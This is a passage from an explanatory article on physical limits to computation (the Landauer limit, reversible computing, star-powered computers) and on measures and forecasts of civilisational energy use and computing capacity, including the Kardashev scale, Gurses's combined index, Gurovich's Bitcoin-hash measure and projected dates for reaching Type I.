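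FLOP/s also don't measure memory or the speed of access to it. Carlsmith gives the example of a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than Izhikevich had, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### The Landauer limit

Today's chips are far from the physical limits on computing efficiency. The best known is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Suppose a memory cell may hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, the computer must therefore release at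 least kT ln 2 of heat.

At a room temperature of 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the microwave background radiation that fills space, the limit is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, so one joule is enough for 3.8 × 10^22 erasures, about 110 times as many.

These figures count erased bits, and each FLOP involves many. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, assume about 1,000 bit operations for a FLOP on 32-bit numbers. This puts the ceiling at room temperature at about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, or 350,000 times Sharma's value for current hardware. Gurses counts only the bits of the result, which would be 32 per FLOP and would raise the ceiling to about 10^19. Sharma's fastest scenario for 2035 needs 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per joule, which ordinary computing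 at room temperature might be unable to reach. Sharma therefore treats the scenario as a stress test.

Carlsmith uses the Landauer limit to put an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. A brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each required FLOP corresponds to at least one bit erasure in the brain, a computer needs no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive. For example, a computer might need many FLOP to imitate a process in which the brain erases a single bit.

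### Why colder computers need larger radiators

A computer turns all the power it uses into heat, and in space it can shed that heat only by radiating it. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates AσT^4 watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. If the power stays the same, halving the temperature requires 16 times the area but, at the Landauer limit, only doubles the number of operations.

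A one-megawatt computer at 300 K needs a radiator of about 2,200 square metres facing dark space. At 30 K, it could perform ten times as many operations, but its radiator would have to cover 22 square kilometres.

Refrigerating the chips cannot reduce the total energy needed for each erasure below kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings, because the refrigerator needs energy to pump heat from the cold chips to those warmer surroundings. As Gurses notes, a radiator can lose heat to the sky only while it is warmer than the microwave background, so the lowest useful temperature for radiating heat into today's universe is about 2.7 K.

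### What reversible computing escapes

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and some logical steps erase none. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none because its input can always be worked out from its output.

A reversible computer uses only steps that can be undone. It carries out a calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing it. Such a machine has no minimum energy per step, but according to Gurses it still loses some energy at each step, and the loss shrinks only if the machine runs more slowly.

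A reversible computer must still erase some memory, both to make room for new answers and, as Wright (2020) points out in *Dyson Spheres*, to correct the errors that every physical system makes. If it had to erase one bit for every million reversible steps, it could perform up to a million times as many steps as a conventional computer running at the Landauer limit on the same power. A rate calculated from the Landauer limit is therefore a ceiling on erasures, and the number of useful operations could be much higher.

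### Limits on speed

A computer's energy would limit its speed even if it released no heat. In 1998, the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a completely distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. It can therefore take no more than 4E/h such steps per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule of E.

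Seth Lloyd applied this theorem in 2000 to an imaginary one-kilogram computer. If it used all the energy in its mass (E = mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules) for computation, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Jiang and Das quote an earlier limit, derived by Hans Bremermann, of 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, about a quarter of Lloyd's figure.

These bounds depend on the energy a computer contains, which it can reuse at each step, while the Landauer limit depends on the energy it turns into heat. In practice, heat is by far the tighter constraint. By Lloyd's formula, 0.2 grams of matter could in principle perform 10^47 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at around room temperature, that rate would require nearly the entire output of the Sun. Even if only a billionth of the matter's energy could be used for computing, about 200 tonnes would be enough to reach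 the same rate.

### Computers around stars

In the late 1990s, the writer Robert Bradbury proposed building a computer powered by a whole star. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls, because it would consist of nested shells of orbiting computers. The innermost shell would run hot on sunlight, and each shell further out would run on the waste heat of the one inside it. Gurses calculates that such a computer, using 10^26 watts at 10^-16 joules per operation, would perform 10^42 operations per second.

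Bradbury's energy per operation is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, so a much higher rate would be physically possible. Jiang and Das calculate a maximum of 4 × 10^46 bits per second for a computer made of diamond running at about 1,000 K, generously assuming that it could use the Sun's whole output.

Wright's 2020 paper takes account of how much sunlight is available as useful work. For a shell at temperature T around a star with surface temperature T_s and power output L, the rate is

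r = L(1 − T/T_s) / (kT ln 2).

The term in brackets is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of the incoming energy that a heat engine could turn into work. A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have a temperature of about 390 K and a Carnot efficiency of 93%, for which the formula gives about 10^47 operations per second. Scharf and Witkowski get the same figure for a shell at 290 K and convert it to about 10^44 FLOP/s. Sharma's Type II civilisation, which uses present-day chips, has less than a hundred-thousandth of that rate.

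A colder shell supports more computation because it extracts slightly more work and needs less energy for each erasure. At about 4 K, the rate would approach 10^49, a hundredfold gain. But a shell's temperature falls only as the inverse square root of its distance from the star, so the 4 K shell would need a radius of roughly 9,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and about 90 million times the area of a shell at the Earth's distance. Wright estimates that a shell a few metres thick at the Earth's distance would use as much material as Jupiter contains. At the same thickness, the 4 K shell would need the mass of tens of thousands of Suns.

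Wright (2023) calculates in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that if a sphere's mass is proportional to its area, its rate of computation grows only as the fourth root of its mass. Doubling the computation therefore takes 16 times the mass. Builders with too little material to surround the star would do best to place what they have as close to the star as the material can survive, because the stronger starlight more than makes up for the lower efficiency at higher temperatures. Wright therefore expects real Dyson spheres to be small and fairly hot.

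The 2023 paper also examines Bradbury's nested shells. Suppose that an inner shell at temperature T₁ passes its waste heat to an outer shell at T₂. Apart from a common factor, the inner shell computes at a rate of

1/T₁ − 1/T_s,

and the outer shell at a rate of

1/T₂ − 1/T₁.

Adding the two cancels the terms in T₁ and leaves 1/T₂ − 1/T_s, which is exactly what the outer shell would have achieved alone. An inner shell therefore adds nothing at the Landauer limit, and it lowers the total with more realistic engines.

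Wright allows an exception for computers that work far above the Landauer limit and use the same energy per operation at any temperature. An outer shell can then extract work from the heat that an inner shell gives off. Wright estimates that five shells with temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could together do work equal to about 3.6 times the star's energy output, and that an unlimited number of shells between those temperatures could do 5.4 times. Bradbury's machine might qualify, since the energy he assumes per operation is far above the limit. Nesting could then make it a few times faster, a small gain compared with the 35,000-fold improvement available from better components.

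Communication across a star-sized computer would also be slow, because light takes more than 16 minutes to cross a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The computer's 10^47 operations per second would therefore suit a vast number of separate tasks much better than one calculation in which every step depended on the last.

### From a rate to a total

The total number of operations a computer performs is its rate multiplied by its running time. A computer that ran at 10^47 operations per second for the Sun's remaining five billion years or so would perform about 1.6 × 10^64 operations.

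Dividing the rate of computation by the rate one brain needs gives the number of minds that could run at once, and dividing the total number of operations by the number in a lifetime gives the number of lives that could ever be lived. A civilisation that saved its energy until the universe was colder could run fewer minds now but support more lives in total.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many simulated people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support. He used Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations per second for each star, 10^13 stars in the supercluster, and 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. These give 10^38 simulated people at any one time. If each lived for a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10^38 fewer lives.

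His book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the calculation to all the stars that fast spacecraft could ever reach:

1. About 10^20 stars, each supporting 10^47 operations per second, give 10^67 operations per second.
2. Stars that shine for about 10^18 seconds (some 30 billion years) bring the total to 10^85 operations.
3. A brain emulation that needs 10^18 operations per second uses roughly 10^27 in a hundred-year life.
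4. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

Many of these inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude without changing the overall conclusion. Using Bradbury's figure for each star would reduce the total by five orders of magnitude. Bostrom also counts each erased bit as one brain operation, and using Scharf and Witkowski's 1,000 bit operations per FLOP would reduce the total by another three. Using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain would reverse that second reduction. If an emulation needed 10^30 FLOP/s, the most demanding estimate in the 2008 review, the total would fall by twelve orders of magnitude.

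Two other assumptions matter much more. The first is that humanity's descendants will spread to 10^20 stars. If they stayed around the Sun, the total would be about 10^20 times smaller. The second is that future people will be digital. Bostrom's comparable estimate for biological humans living on planets is 10^35 lives, so assuming digital people multiplies the result by 10^23.

That second assumption is partly philosophical, because it requires a running emulation to count as a person's life. Shiller observes that counting operations avoids deciding where one digital individual ends and another begins, but requires some idea of what a given number of operations amounts to. Bostrom supplies one by assuming that an emulation with a brain's worth of operations would have a human being's experiences. Whether it would doesn't depend on the energy of the stars or the efficiency of the computers.

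## Can power and efficiency be combined in one measure?

Multiplying power by computing efficiency gives the number of calculations a civilisation could perform each second. But people also use energy to print books, send messages and build machines. In September 2026, Gurses proposed an index that covers all of these by adding an efficiency score to the Kardashev index.

### What counts as an operation

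Gurses counts what he calls control operations. A control operation puts something that can be in either of two states into a state chosen in advance, whatever state it was in before. A logic gate does this when it overwrites its output with a 0 or a 1. A choice among more than two options counts as more than one operation. For example, a ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in cells, picks one of 20 amino acids at each step, which counts as log₂ 20, or about 4.3, operations.

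The operations fall into four classes, depending on what happens to the chosen bit:

- **Processing** uses the bit and then overwrites it.
- **Storage** keeps it in place.
- **Transfer** recreates it somewhere else.
- **Construction** builds it into a product, such as a protein or a computer chip.

Heating a house, burning fuel and driving a car don't count as control operations, because they change matter without putting it into specified states. Most of the energy people use today therefore adds to a civilisation's power but not to its number of control operations.

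### Working out the index

If each operation takes ε joules, a civilisation with a power of P watts can perform at most

Ω = P/ε

operations per second. This is a capacity, like the two billion brain-equivalents that Sharma calculated for humanity, and assumes that all of P goes to one kind of operation.

The efficiency index B compares ε with the Landauer limit at 2.725 K, the temperature of the microwave background, which is 2.61 × 10^-23 joules:

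B = log10(2.61 × 10^-23 / ε) / 10.

An operation at that limit has a B of 0, and each tenfold increase in its energy cost lowers B by 0.1. The combined index, written with the Greek letter xi, is

Ξ = K + B.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves, so Ξ rises by 0.1 whenever either power or efficiency increases tenfold. For today's logic gates, the calculation goes as follows:

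1. Switching one gate takes 6.5 × 10^-16 joules of electricity, according to an industry roadmap.
2. Delivering a joule of electricity takes about 2.3 joules of primary energy, so each switch costs 1.5 × 10^-15 joules.
3. Dividing 2.61 × 10^-23 by that cost gives 1.74 × 10^-8, which has a logarithm of −7.76. B is therefore −0.78.
4. Adding humanity's K of 0.73 gives a Ξ of −0.05.

At this energy per switch, humanity's 1.9 × 10^13 watts could switch 1.3 × 10^28 gates per second. A Ξ of 0 corresponds to a civilisation that uses a million watts and computes with the minimum energy per operation at 2.7 K. Humanity has 19 million times as much power, yet could perform only a third as many operations because its gates use almost 60 million times that minimum.

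### Where past gains came from

Gurses uses the index, Ξ, to split the growth in humanity's capacity between power and efficiency. He mainly compares ENIAC, an electronic computer from the 1940s, with the supercomputer El Capitan. ENIAC used 3.2 joules of primary energy per operation and El Capitan uses 5.9 × 10^-13 joules, a fall of 12.7 orders of magnitude. Humanity's power use grew only sixfold between 1950 and 2025. Ξ therefore rose by 1.35, of which efficiency contributed 1.27 and power 0.08.

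Efficiency also dominates in the other classes, although the comparisons start at different dates:

| Class | First and last technology | Joules per operation | Rise in B | Rise in K | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | ENIAC to El Capitan | 3.2 to 5.9 × 10^-13 | 1.27 | 0.08 | 94% |
| Processing | Mechanical calculator (1856) to modern adder circuit | 3.8 to 2.2 × 10^-15 | 1.52 | 0.13 | 92% |
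| Storage | Scribe (793) to solid-state drive | 29 to 1.0 × 10^-9 | 1.04 | 0.23 | 82% |
| Transfer | Optical telegraph (1795) to fibre-optic module | 1,700 to 4.9 × 10^-11 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 90% |
| Construction | Jacquard loom (1804) to ribosome | 0.61 to 1.0 × 10^-18 | 1.78 | 0.15 | 92% |
| Construction | Jacquard loom (1804) to chip factory, per transistor | 0.61 to 1.7 × 10^-3 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 63% |

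The results for construction depend heavily on whether ribosomes count as human technology. Gurses includes them from 1977, when biologists first made bacteria produce a human hormone from a synthetic gene. But evolution had already made the ribosome efficient, and people only learned to give it new instructions. If construction is measured instead by the transistors made in chip factories, which are entirely human inventions, efficiency accounts for a much smaller share of the gain.

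Power contributed more than efficiency to the growth in processing between 1 CE and 1946. Ξ for processing rose by 0.23 over that period, and power accounted for 0.16 of the rise. Efficiency also improved, from about 12 joules per addition on an abacus to 2.2 on the Comptometer, a mechanical calculator of 1913. The abacus estimate is rough because it uses the speed of a champion from 1946, but electronics clearly changed the balance between power and efficiency.

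The split also omits a large part of the growth in actual computing, because it assumes that humanity spends all its power on processing at both the start and the end of the comparison. It therefore doesn't count changes in the share of power that goes to computers. ENIAC drew about half a megawatt of primary energy, while the world's data centres drew about 130 billion watts in 2025, or 250,000 times as much. Power contributed only 6% of the rise in capacity, but actual computing has also grown because people use a much larger share of their energy for computers.

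Gains in computing efficiency have slowed. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946, or grown tenfold about every five years. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger later found that since 2000 they had doubled only about every 2.6 years, so a tenfold gain now takes closer to nine years.

### Why smaller parts have the same limit

Much of this progress came from making components smaller, but Gurses shows that moving down Barrow's levels, from molecules to atoms to nuclei, does not lower the minimum energy needed for an operation. The Landauer limit depends only on temperature, so it is the same whether a mechanical switch, an atom or the spin of a nucleus holds the bit.

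ENIAC's vacuum tubes had the same thermal limit as today's transistors but operated much further above it. The energy needed to switch a device has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since ENIAC. Gurses attributes 4.4 to 5.4 of these to shrinking the transistor and considers this an upper estimate. The remaining 6.3 to 7.3 came from replacing the tube with an early transistor, which involved new physics as well as a smaller size.

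Confining a particle to a smaller space gives it more energy, so some operations at very small scales need much more energy than the thermal limit. Gurses estimates that confining a proton or neutron within a nucleus takes about 10^11 times the thermal limit at 2.7 K. The nucleus stores this energy, so a civilisation might recover some of it, but working at this scale saves no energy compared with setting the state of a larger object.

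Nuclei are more useful as a source of power, because fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases far more energy than burning a kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen combined. At a fixed rate of fuel use, switching from burning to fusion would add 0.76 to K.

### More power or better gates?

Reaching Type I would raise humanity's K by 0.27. Reducing the energy use of logic gates to the thermal limit at room temperature (about 300 kelvin) would raise B by 0.57 without any additional power. The table compares these and other changes, each starting from today's gates and power.

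| Change | Increase in operations per second | Gain in Ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Type I power | 525 times | 0.27 |
| Gates with a wide margin against thermal errors, at 300 K | about 5,000 times | 0.37 |
| Gates at the thermal limit, 300 K | about 500,000 times | 0.57 |
| Gates at the thermal limit, 2.7 K | almost 60 million times | 0.78 |
| Type II power | 5 trillion times | 1.27 |

The margin against errors matters because random heat can flip a switch that uses too little energy. Gurses sets it high enough for a very fast switch to run for about the age of the universe without such an error. A slower switch can be reliable with less energy, so this margin is not a physical limit. No machine could quite reach the ideal in the 2.7 K row, because its radiator would have to be infinitely large.

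Better gates could therefore increase computing capacity by more than reaching Type I would. Multiplying humanity's power by 500,000, which would take K to about 1.3, would match the maximum gain from better gates at room temperature, and any further growth in power would exceed it. Operations that erase information have an efficiency limit. To compute more after reaching it, a civilisation would need more power, a colder place to send its heat or, for logic, reversible computing.

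The size of a possible gain also doesn't indicate how easy it would be to achieve. The industry roadmap that supplies today's figure for a gate projects that the energy per switch will roughly halve in ten years, from 6.5 × 10^-16 joules in 2023 to 3.3 × 10^-16 in 2033. Reaching the thermal limit would take about 19 halvings. Superconducting circuits may offer a faster route. Gurses places experimental ones, with cooling energy included, 1.9 to 4.9 orders of magnitude above the room-temperature limit, compared with 5.7 for ordinary gates.

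### How the ranking of machines changes

The index can also rate a single machine, using the machine's own power instead of humanity's. The Internet's networks drew about 34 billion watts of electricity in 2021, more than a thousand times as much as El Capitan, yet El Capitan has the higher Ξ.

| System | K | B | Ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | −0.03 | −2.31 | −2.33 |
| Internet | 0.49 | −1.85 | −1.36 |
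| AI server with eight Nvidia H200 chips | −0.16 | −0.98 | −1.15 |
| El Capitan | 0.18 | −1.04 | −0.85 |

(K includes the energy lost in generating electricity, and some sums differ by 0.01 because of rounding.)

Dividing a working machine's power by its energy per operation gives its speed, so the Ξ ranking orders machines by operations per second. El Capitan performs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, and the Internet's score corresponds to about 10^15 bits delivered per second. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that overtook El Capitan in June 2026, reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). At Gurses's rate of 64 operations per FLOP, its Ξ would be −0.84, only 0.01 higher than El Capitan's.

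The highest score Gurses found for a machine already built was −0.81, for a cluster of 9,216 Google Ironwood AI chips. A planned campus with 400,000 Nvidia processors would score −0.64.

### World energy per Bitcoin hash

Five months before Gurses's paper, Gurovich (2026) proposed a different way to account for what people achieve with energy in *Kardashev's Conundrum*. He criticised forecasts based on growth in energy use, then divided the power humanity uses by the rate at which the Bitcoin network calculates hashes.

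A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length that looks random. Bitcoin miners run one on different inputs until the result falls below a target. The first to succeed adds a block of transactions to the currency's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. Gurovich chose Bitcoin mining because anyone can check the network's total hash rate from public records, which is not true of other global computing.

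Gurovich's measure is P/H, in joules per hash, where H is the number of hashes per second. The network ran at about 7 million hashes per second in 2009 and 6.2 × 10^20 in 2024. World energy use per hash fell from roughly 2 million joules to 3 × 10^-8 joules, or about 14 orders of magnitude. He interprets this fall as a record of computing's growing energy efficiency.

He acknowledges that nearly all the change comes from the hash rate, since humanity's power rose by only about 30%. But the hash rate can rise because machines become more efficient or because people run more of them, and separate data on mining make it possible to estimate how much each contributed:

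1. Mining on ordinary processors took about 4 × 10^-6 joules per hash, according to *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013).
2. By June 2024, the figure was 2.8 × 10^-11 joules, according to Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, in *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. Better hardware therefore accounts for about five orders of magnitude.
3. At the earlier efficiency, 7 million hashes per second would have taken about 28 watts. The network of June 2024 used 138 terawatt-hours a year, or 16 billion watts. This growth in mining's power accounts for the other nine.

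Most of the fall reflects the growth of one industry, Bitcoin mining, from almost nothing. *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) also starts at 7 million hashes per second, which is its estimate of the computing power available to Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. For 2009, Gurovich in effect divides all of humanity's energy use by the work of one early miner. The rest of the world's computers already had far more capacity, which Hilbert and López put at 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007.

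Data for a shorter period show a similar split. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) found that the number of hashes per day rose from 10^15 to 10^25 between September 2010 and May 2020, while the efficiency of the best mining hardware doubled about every ten months. At that pace, efficiency would have improved about 3,000-fold over the period, accounting for about three and a half of the ten orders of magnitude by which daily hashes grew.

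Even the improvement in mining hardware is a poor guide to computing in general. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, describes how miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to chips built only for mining, which are more efficient because they are less versatile. At Koomey's recent rate, the efficiency of ordinary computers would have risen about 55-fold in 15 years, compared with 140,000-fold for mining hardware.

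More recently, the hash rate and the world's computing capacity have moved in opposite directions. ChinaTechNews's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that the hash rate fell from above 10^21 per second in late 2025 to about 8.7 × 10^20 in late July 2026, as mining became less profitable and some companies turned to AI. If world energy use stayed the same, this fall would raise Gurovich's measure by about 15%, suggesting that civilisation had become worse at computing. Yet the amount of AI compute added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in a Chinese news report by 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

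Few miners may have made the switch. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* describes a survey in which only about 10% had already moved some of their power to AI or similar computing. But a measure of civilisation's computing shouldn't worsen when mining becomes unprofitable, whatever the miners do next. Gurovich accepts that a permanent stall or reversal in the hash rate would undermine his measure, and that another denominator, such as the world's total FLOP/s, would give a different history.

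His measure also does not reflect a civilisation's size. If humanity doubled both its power and its hash rate, P/H would stay the same, whereas Ξ rises with power. Gurovich would call a civilisation Type II when P/H approached the thermodynamic minimum for a hash. Since P includes energy for heating, transport and everything else, a civilisation could reach that minimum only by devoting almost all its energy to hashing. Bitcoin mining used about 0.08% of humanity's energy in 2024.

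### Which operations are worth counting?

Gurses's measure applies much more widely, but its results depend on what he counts as one operation. He counts 64 operations for each 64-bit FLOP and 16 for each 16-bit one, which makes the AI server in the table about three times as efficient as El Capitan. Counting every FLOP equally would make the server 13 times as efficient. Neither count includes all the switching inside the chips, and El Capitan uses enough energy per counted operation to switch about 400 gates once each.

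This uncertainty is small compared with the differences between classes of operation. If humanity devoted all its power to one class, its Ξ would be 0.27 for building proteins with ribosomes, −0.05 for switching gates, −0.63 for writing to solid-state drives and −1.25 for making transistors. These scores span 15 orders of magnitude in operations per second. Gurses takes the highest as a civilisation's overall capacity, which for humanity would be protein building. He also keeps a separate capacity for each class, because one kind of operation can't replace another. Building proteins, for example, can't deliver an email. Comparing the Internet with El Capitan raises the same problem, because the Internet is rated for moving bits and El Capitan for processing them.

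Counting operations also doesn't measure whether the result is useful. Gurses acknowledges that a random pattern scores as highly as a working machine with the same number of specified bits. He counts 256 operations for each Bitcoin hash, which would give the whole network of 2024 a Ξ of about −0.54, well above El Capitan's. The network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that miners find a block about every ten minutes, however many compete. Extra hashing makes the ledger harder to attack but doesn't help the network record transactions faster.

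## What does past growth in energy use say about the next few centuries?

Humanity would need about 525 times its present power to reach Type I and about 5 trillion times to reach Type II. Several researchers have estimated when we might reach these levels by extending past growth in energy use. Their estimates for Type I range from the next century to tens of thousands of years from now, depending on the growth rate and the shape of the curve they assume.

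### Kardashev's 1% a year

If power grows by a constant fraction r each year, the time it takes to rise from P₀ to P is

t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1 + r).

Kardashev started from 4 × 10^12 watts in 1964 and assumed growth of 1% a year. His Type II level is 10^14 times higher. Reaching it would take 3,240 years, which is the natural logarithm of 10^14 (32.2) divided by that of 1.01 (0.00995). Kardashev gave 3,200. His Type III level is 10^25 times the starting level and would take 5,785 years to reach, which he gave as 5,800.

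Kardashev considered these totals very high but saw "no reasons why the tempo of increase" should slow substantially. His 1% annual growth rate was cautious. Gurovich, in the paper that measures world energy per Bitcoin hash, points out that Kardashev also cited Putnam's 1948 projection of 3–4% a year for the following sixty years.

Growth averaged between 1% and 3% a year. At 1%, humanity's power use would have reached 7.3 × 10^12 watts by 2025, and at 3% it would have reached 2.4 × 10^13 watts. Actual use was 1.9 × 10^13 watts.

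### A line and a curve that fit equally well

Gurovich tested Kardashev's assumption on world energy data for 1965 to 2024, when power use rose from 4.95 to 20.16 trillion watts. His 2024 figure is about 8% above the Energy Institute's current one. He fitted an exponential curve, which grows by a constant 2.01% a year, and a straight line, which grows by a constant 0.244 trillion watts a year. Each explains 98.7% of the variation in the data.

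Starting from the power used in 2025, the exponential gives these dates:

1. Type I is 525 times present power, and ln 525 is 6.26. Dividing by 0.0201 gives 312 years, or about 2337.
2. Type II is 5.25 × 10^12 times present power, which has a natural logarithm of 29.3. Dividing by 0.0201 gives 1,457 years, or about 3480.

Gurovich sets Type II at the Sun's full output, which takes a little longer to reach, and his table gives the year 3547. His text once gives "~3500 yr" as a duration, apparently mistaking the date for a length of time.

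On the straight-line projection, energy use would reach Type I in about 41,000 years and match the Sun's output in 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

The table shows how much the dates depend on the growth rate, again starting from 2025.

| Growth per year | Basis | Doubling time (years) | Years to Type I | Years to Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Kardashev's assumption | 70 | 630 | 2,900 |
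| 1.4% | Actual growth, 2015–2025 | 50 | 450 | 2,100 |
| 2.01% | Gurovich's fit, 1965–2024 | 34 | 310 | 1,460 |
| 3% | Low end of Putnam's projection | 23 | 210 | 990 |

If energy use grows exponentially, the date it reaches the Type I threshold depends far more on the growth rate than on how the threshold or energy use is defined. Halving the growth rate doubles the time needed. Raising the threshold from 10^16 watts to all the sunlight reaching the Earth, 17 times as much, adds only about 140 years at 2.01% growth a year. Counting energy by the substitution method instead of the direct one brings the date forward by about four years.

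### Has anyone falsified exponential growth?

Gurovich's results rule out energy growth of 1% a year because actual growth was faster, and faster exponential growth reaches Type II sooner. This finding is much narrower than the "statistical falsification of exponential energy growth" in his subtitle.

They don't rule out exponential growth in general. Gurovich compared the two fits using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. The line scored better by 5.5 points, but that difference had a standard error of about 18, so he rightly calls the two statistically indistinguishable. Later in the paper, he still calls the observed growth "sub-exponential", which this comparison does not support.

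He also objects that an exponential curve always rises, whereas world energy use fell in 2009 and 2020, but a rising straight line cannot reproduce those falls either. His other objection is that growth in one year tends to resemble growth in the year before, with a correlation of 0.35, so the yearly changes are not independent. That counts against a model in which each year's growth is an independent random draw, but energy use can follow an exponential trend even if its yearly changes are correlated.

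Gurovich also rejects the line because it reaches Type II only long after the Sun will have died. But the trend would still be coherent, and would mean that humanity never reaches Type II. His strongest argument against long-lasting exponential growth is that its waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

More recent figures slightly favour the line, which has the world's yearly energy use rising by 7.7 EJ each year. By the Energy Institute's count, yearly supply rose by 76.5 EJ between 2015 and 2025, or 7.65 EJ a year. Growth of 2.01% a year would have added about 117 EJ. Percentage growth has also slowed: Gurovich's first and last values imply an average of 2.4% a year since 1965, compared with 1.4% in the latest decade. The latest decade shows no sign of growth holding at 2%, but a single decade that included a pandemic is weak evidence about the next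 three centuries.

The choice of curve makes little difference in the near future. If both curves start from the power used in 2025, they differ by only 8% in 2035, but the gap grows quickly after that.

| Year | Straight line (W) | K | 2.01% a year (W) | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 2.8 × 10^13 | 0.74 | 3.8 × 10^13 | 0.76 |
| 2100 | 3.7 × 10^13 | 0.76 | 8.6 × 10^13 | 0.79 |
| 2200 | 6.2 × 10^13 | 0.78 | 6.4 × 10^14 | 0.88 |
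| 3025 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 0.84 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.60 |

### How uncertain is the growth rate?

Gurovich puts the uncertainty in his growth rate at only ±0.03 percentage points, which would move the date of Type I by about five years either way. He warns that this margin is too narrow, because the sixty yearly values are not independent and come from a single civilisation. The margin also depends on the assumption that growth is exponential.

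*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (Millis, 2011) gives a much wider range. Millis wanted to know when humanity would have enough energy to launch a starship. He found that world energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year from 1980 to 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. If that average continued, humanity would reach Type I, which he set at 2.1 × 10^16 watts, in 2390. Growth rates one standard deviation above and below the average gave dates from 2209 to 6498 for Type I and from 2873 to 21272 for Type II.

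The standard deviation measures how much growth varies from one year to the next, and years of fast and slow growth largely cancel out over centuries. If the yearly rates were independent, the uncertainty in their average would be about 0.33 percentage points, and Millis's range for Type I would shrink to roughly 2330–2470. That narrower range is valid only if the long-run average growth rate stays the same. Millis's range is too wide as a measure of sampling error, but it may be a better guide to how far off a forecast could be.

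Millis defends a constant growth rate by arguing that resource depletion could slow growth, but unforeseen energy sources could just as easily sustain it. That uncertainty justifies a wide range of dates but does little to support the date in the middle of that range.

### Forecasts by energy source

A single growth rate ignores where the energy comes from. In 2022, Jiang, Feng and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Great Filter*, modelled fossil fuels, nuclear power and renewables separately and projected that humanity would reach Type I in 2371. They made these assumptions:

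- **Fossil fuels** grow at their historical rate until 2030, then fall to 1% of their 2030 level by 2050. The decline starts at about 2% a year and steepens to 39%.
- **Nuclear power** grows by 2.47% a year, the International Energy Agency's most favourable projection.
- **Renewables** grow by 2.17% a year, their average from 1971 to 2018.

Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025. If they almost disappeared by 2050, as assumed, while other sources grew by little more than 2% a year, total energy use would fall by well over half. Jiang and colleagues accept that progress up the scale could halt or reverse for a time.

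After 2050, their model again assumes essentially exponential growth, for more than three centuries. They criticise an earlier projection of 2347 for relying on simple exponential growth without practical limits, but their more detailed model gives a date only 24 years later, 2371. They acknowledge that this is probably too early, because sustaining 2.47% annual growth in nuclear power would be difficult. Nuclear power grew by only 0.55% a year from 1998 to 2017.

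However, slower nuclear growth would make little difference; the growth rate of renewables matters much more. Under their assumptions, nuclear power and renewables would each supply about half the energy in 2371. If nuclear power contributed almost nothing, renewables would need only one more doubling, which takes 32 years at 2.17% a year.

In their later paper, Jiang and Das fitted a growth rate of about 4% a year for renewables and estimated that humanity would reach Type I in 2271. But their table of results gives dates in an impossible order. With nuclear power growing by 1.57% a year, it shows humanity reaching 2.03 × 10^17 watts in 2271 but the lower level of 10^16 watts only in about 2636. By their published formula, renewables alone would pass 10^16 watts around 2256 and 2.03 × 10^17 watts around 2331, and neither date appears in the table. The 2271 estimate is therefore unreliable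 even if renewables do keep growing by 4% a year.

Jiang and colleagues also cite Michio Kaku's estimate that humanity will reach Type I in 100 to 200 years if growth averages 3% a year. At that rate, reaching Type I from present power would take about 210 years.

### A machine-learning forecast to 2060

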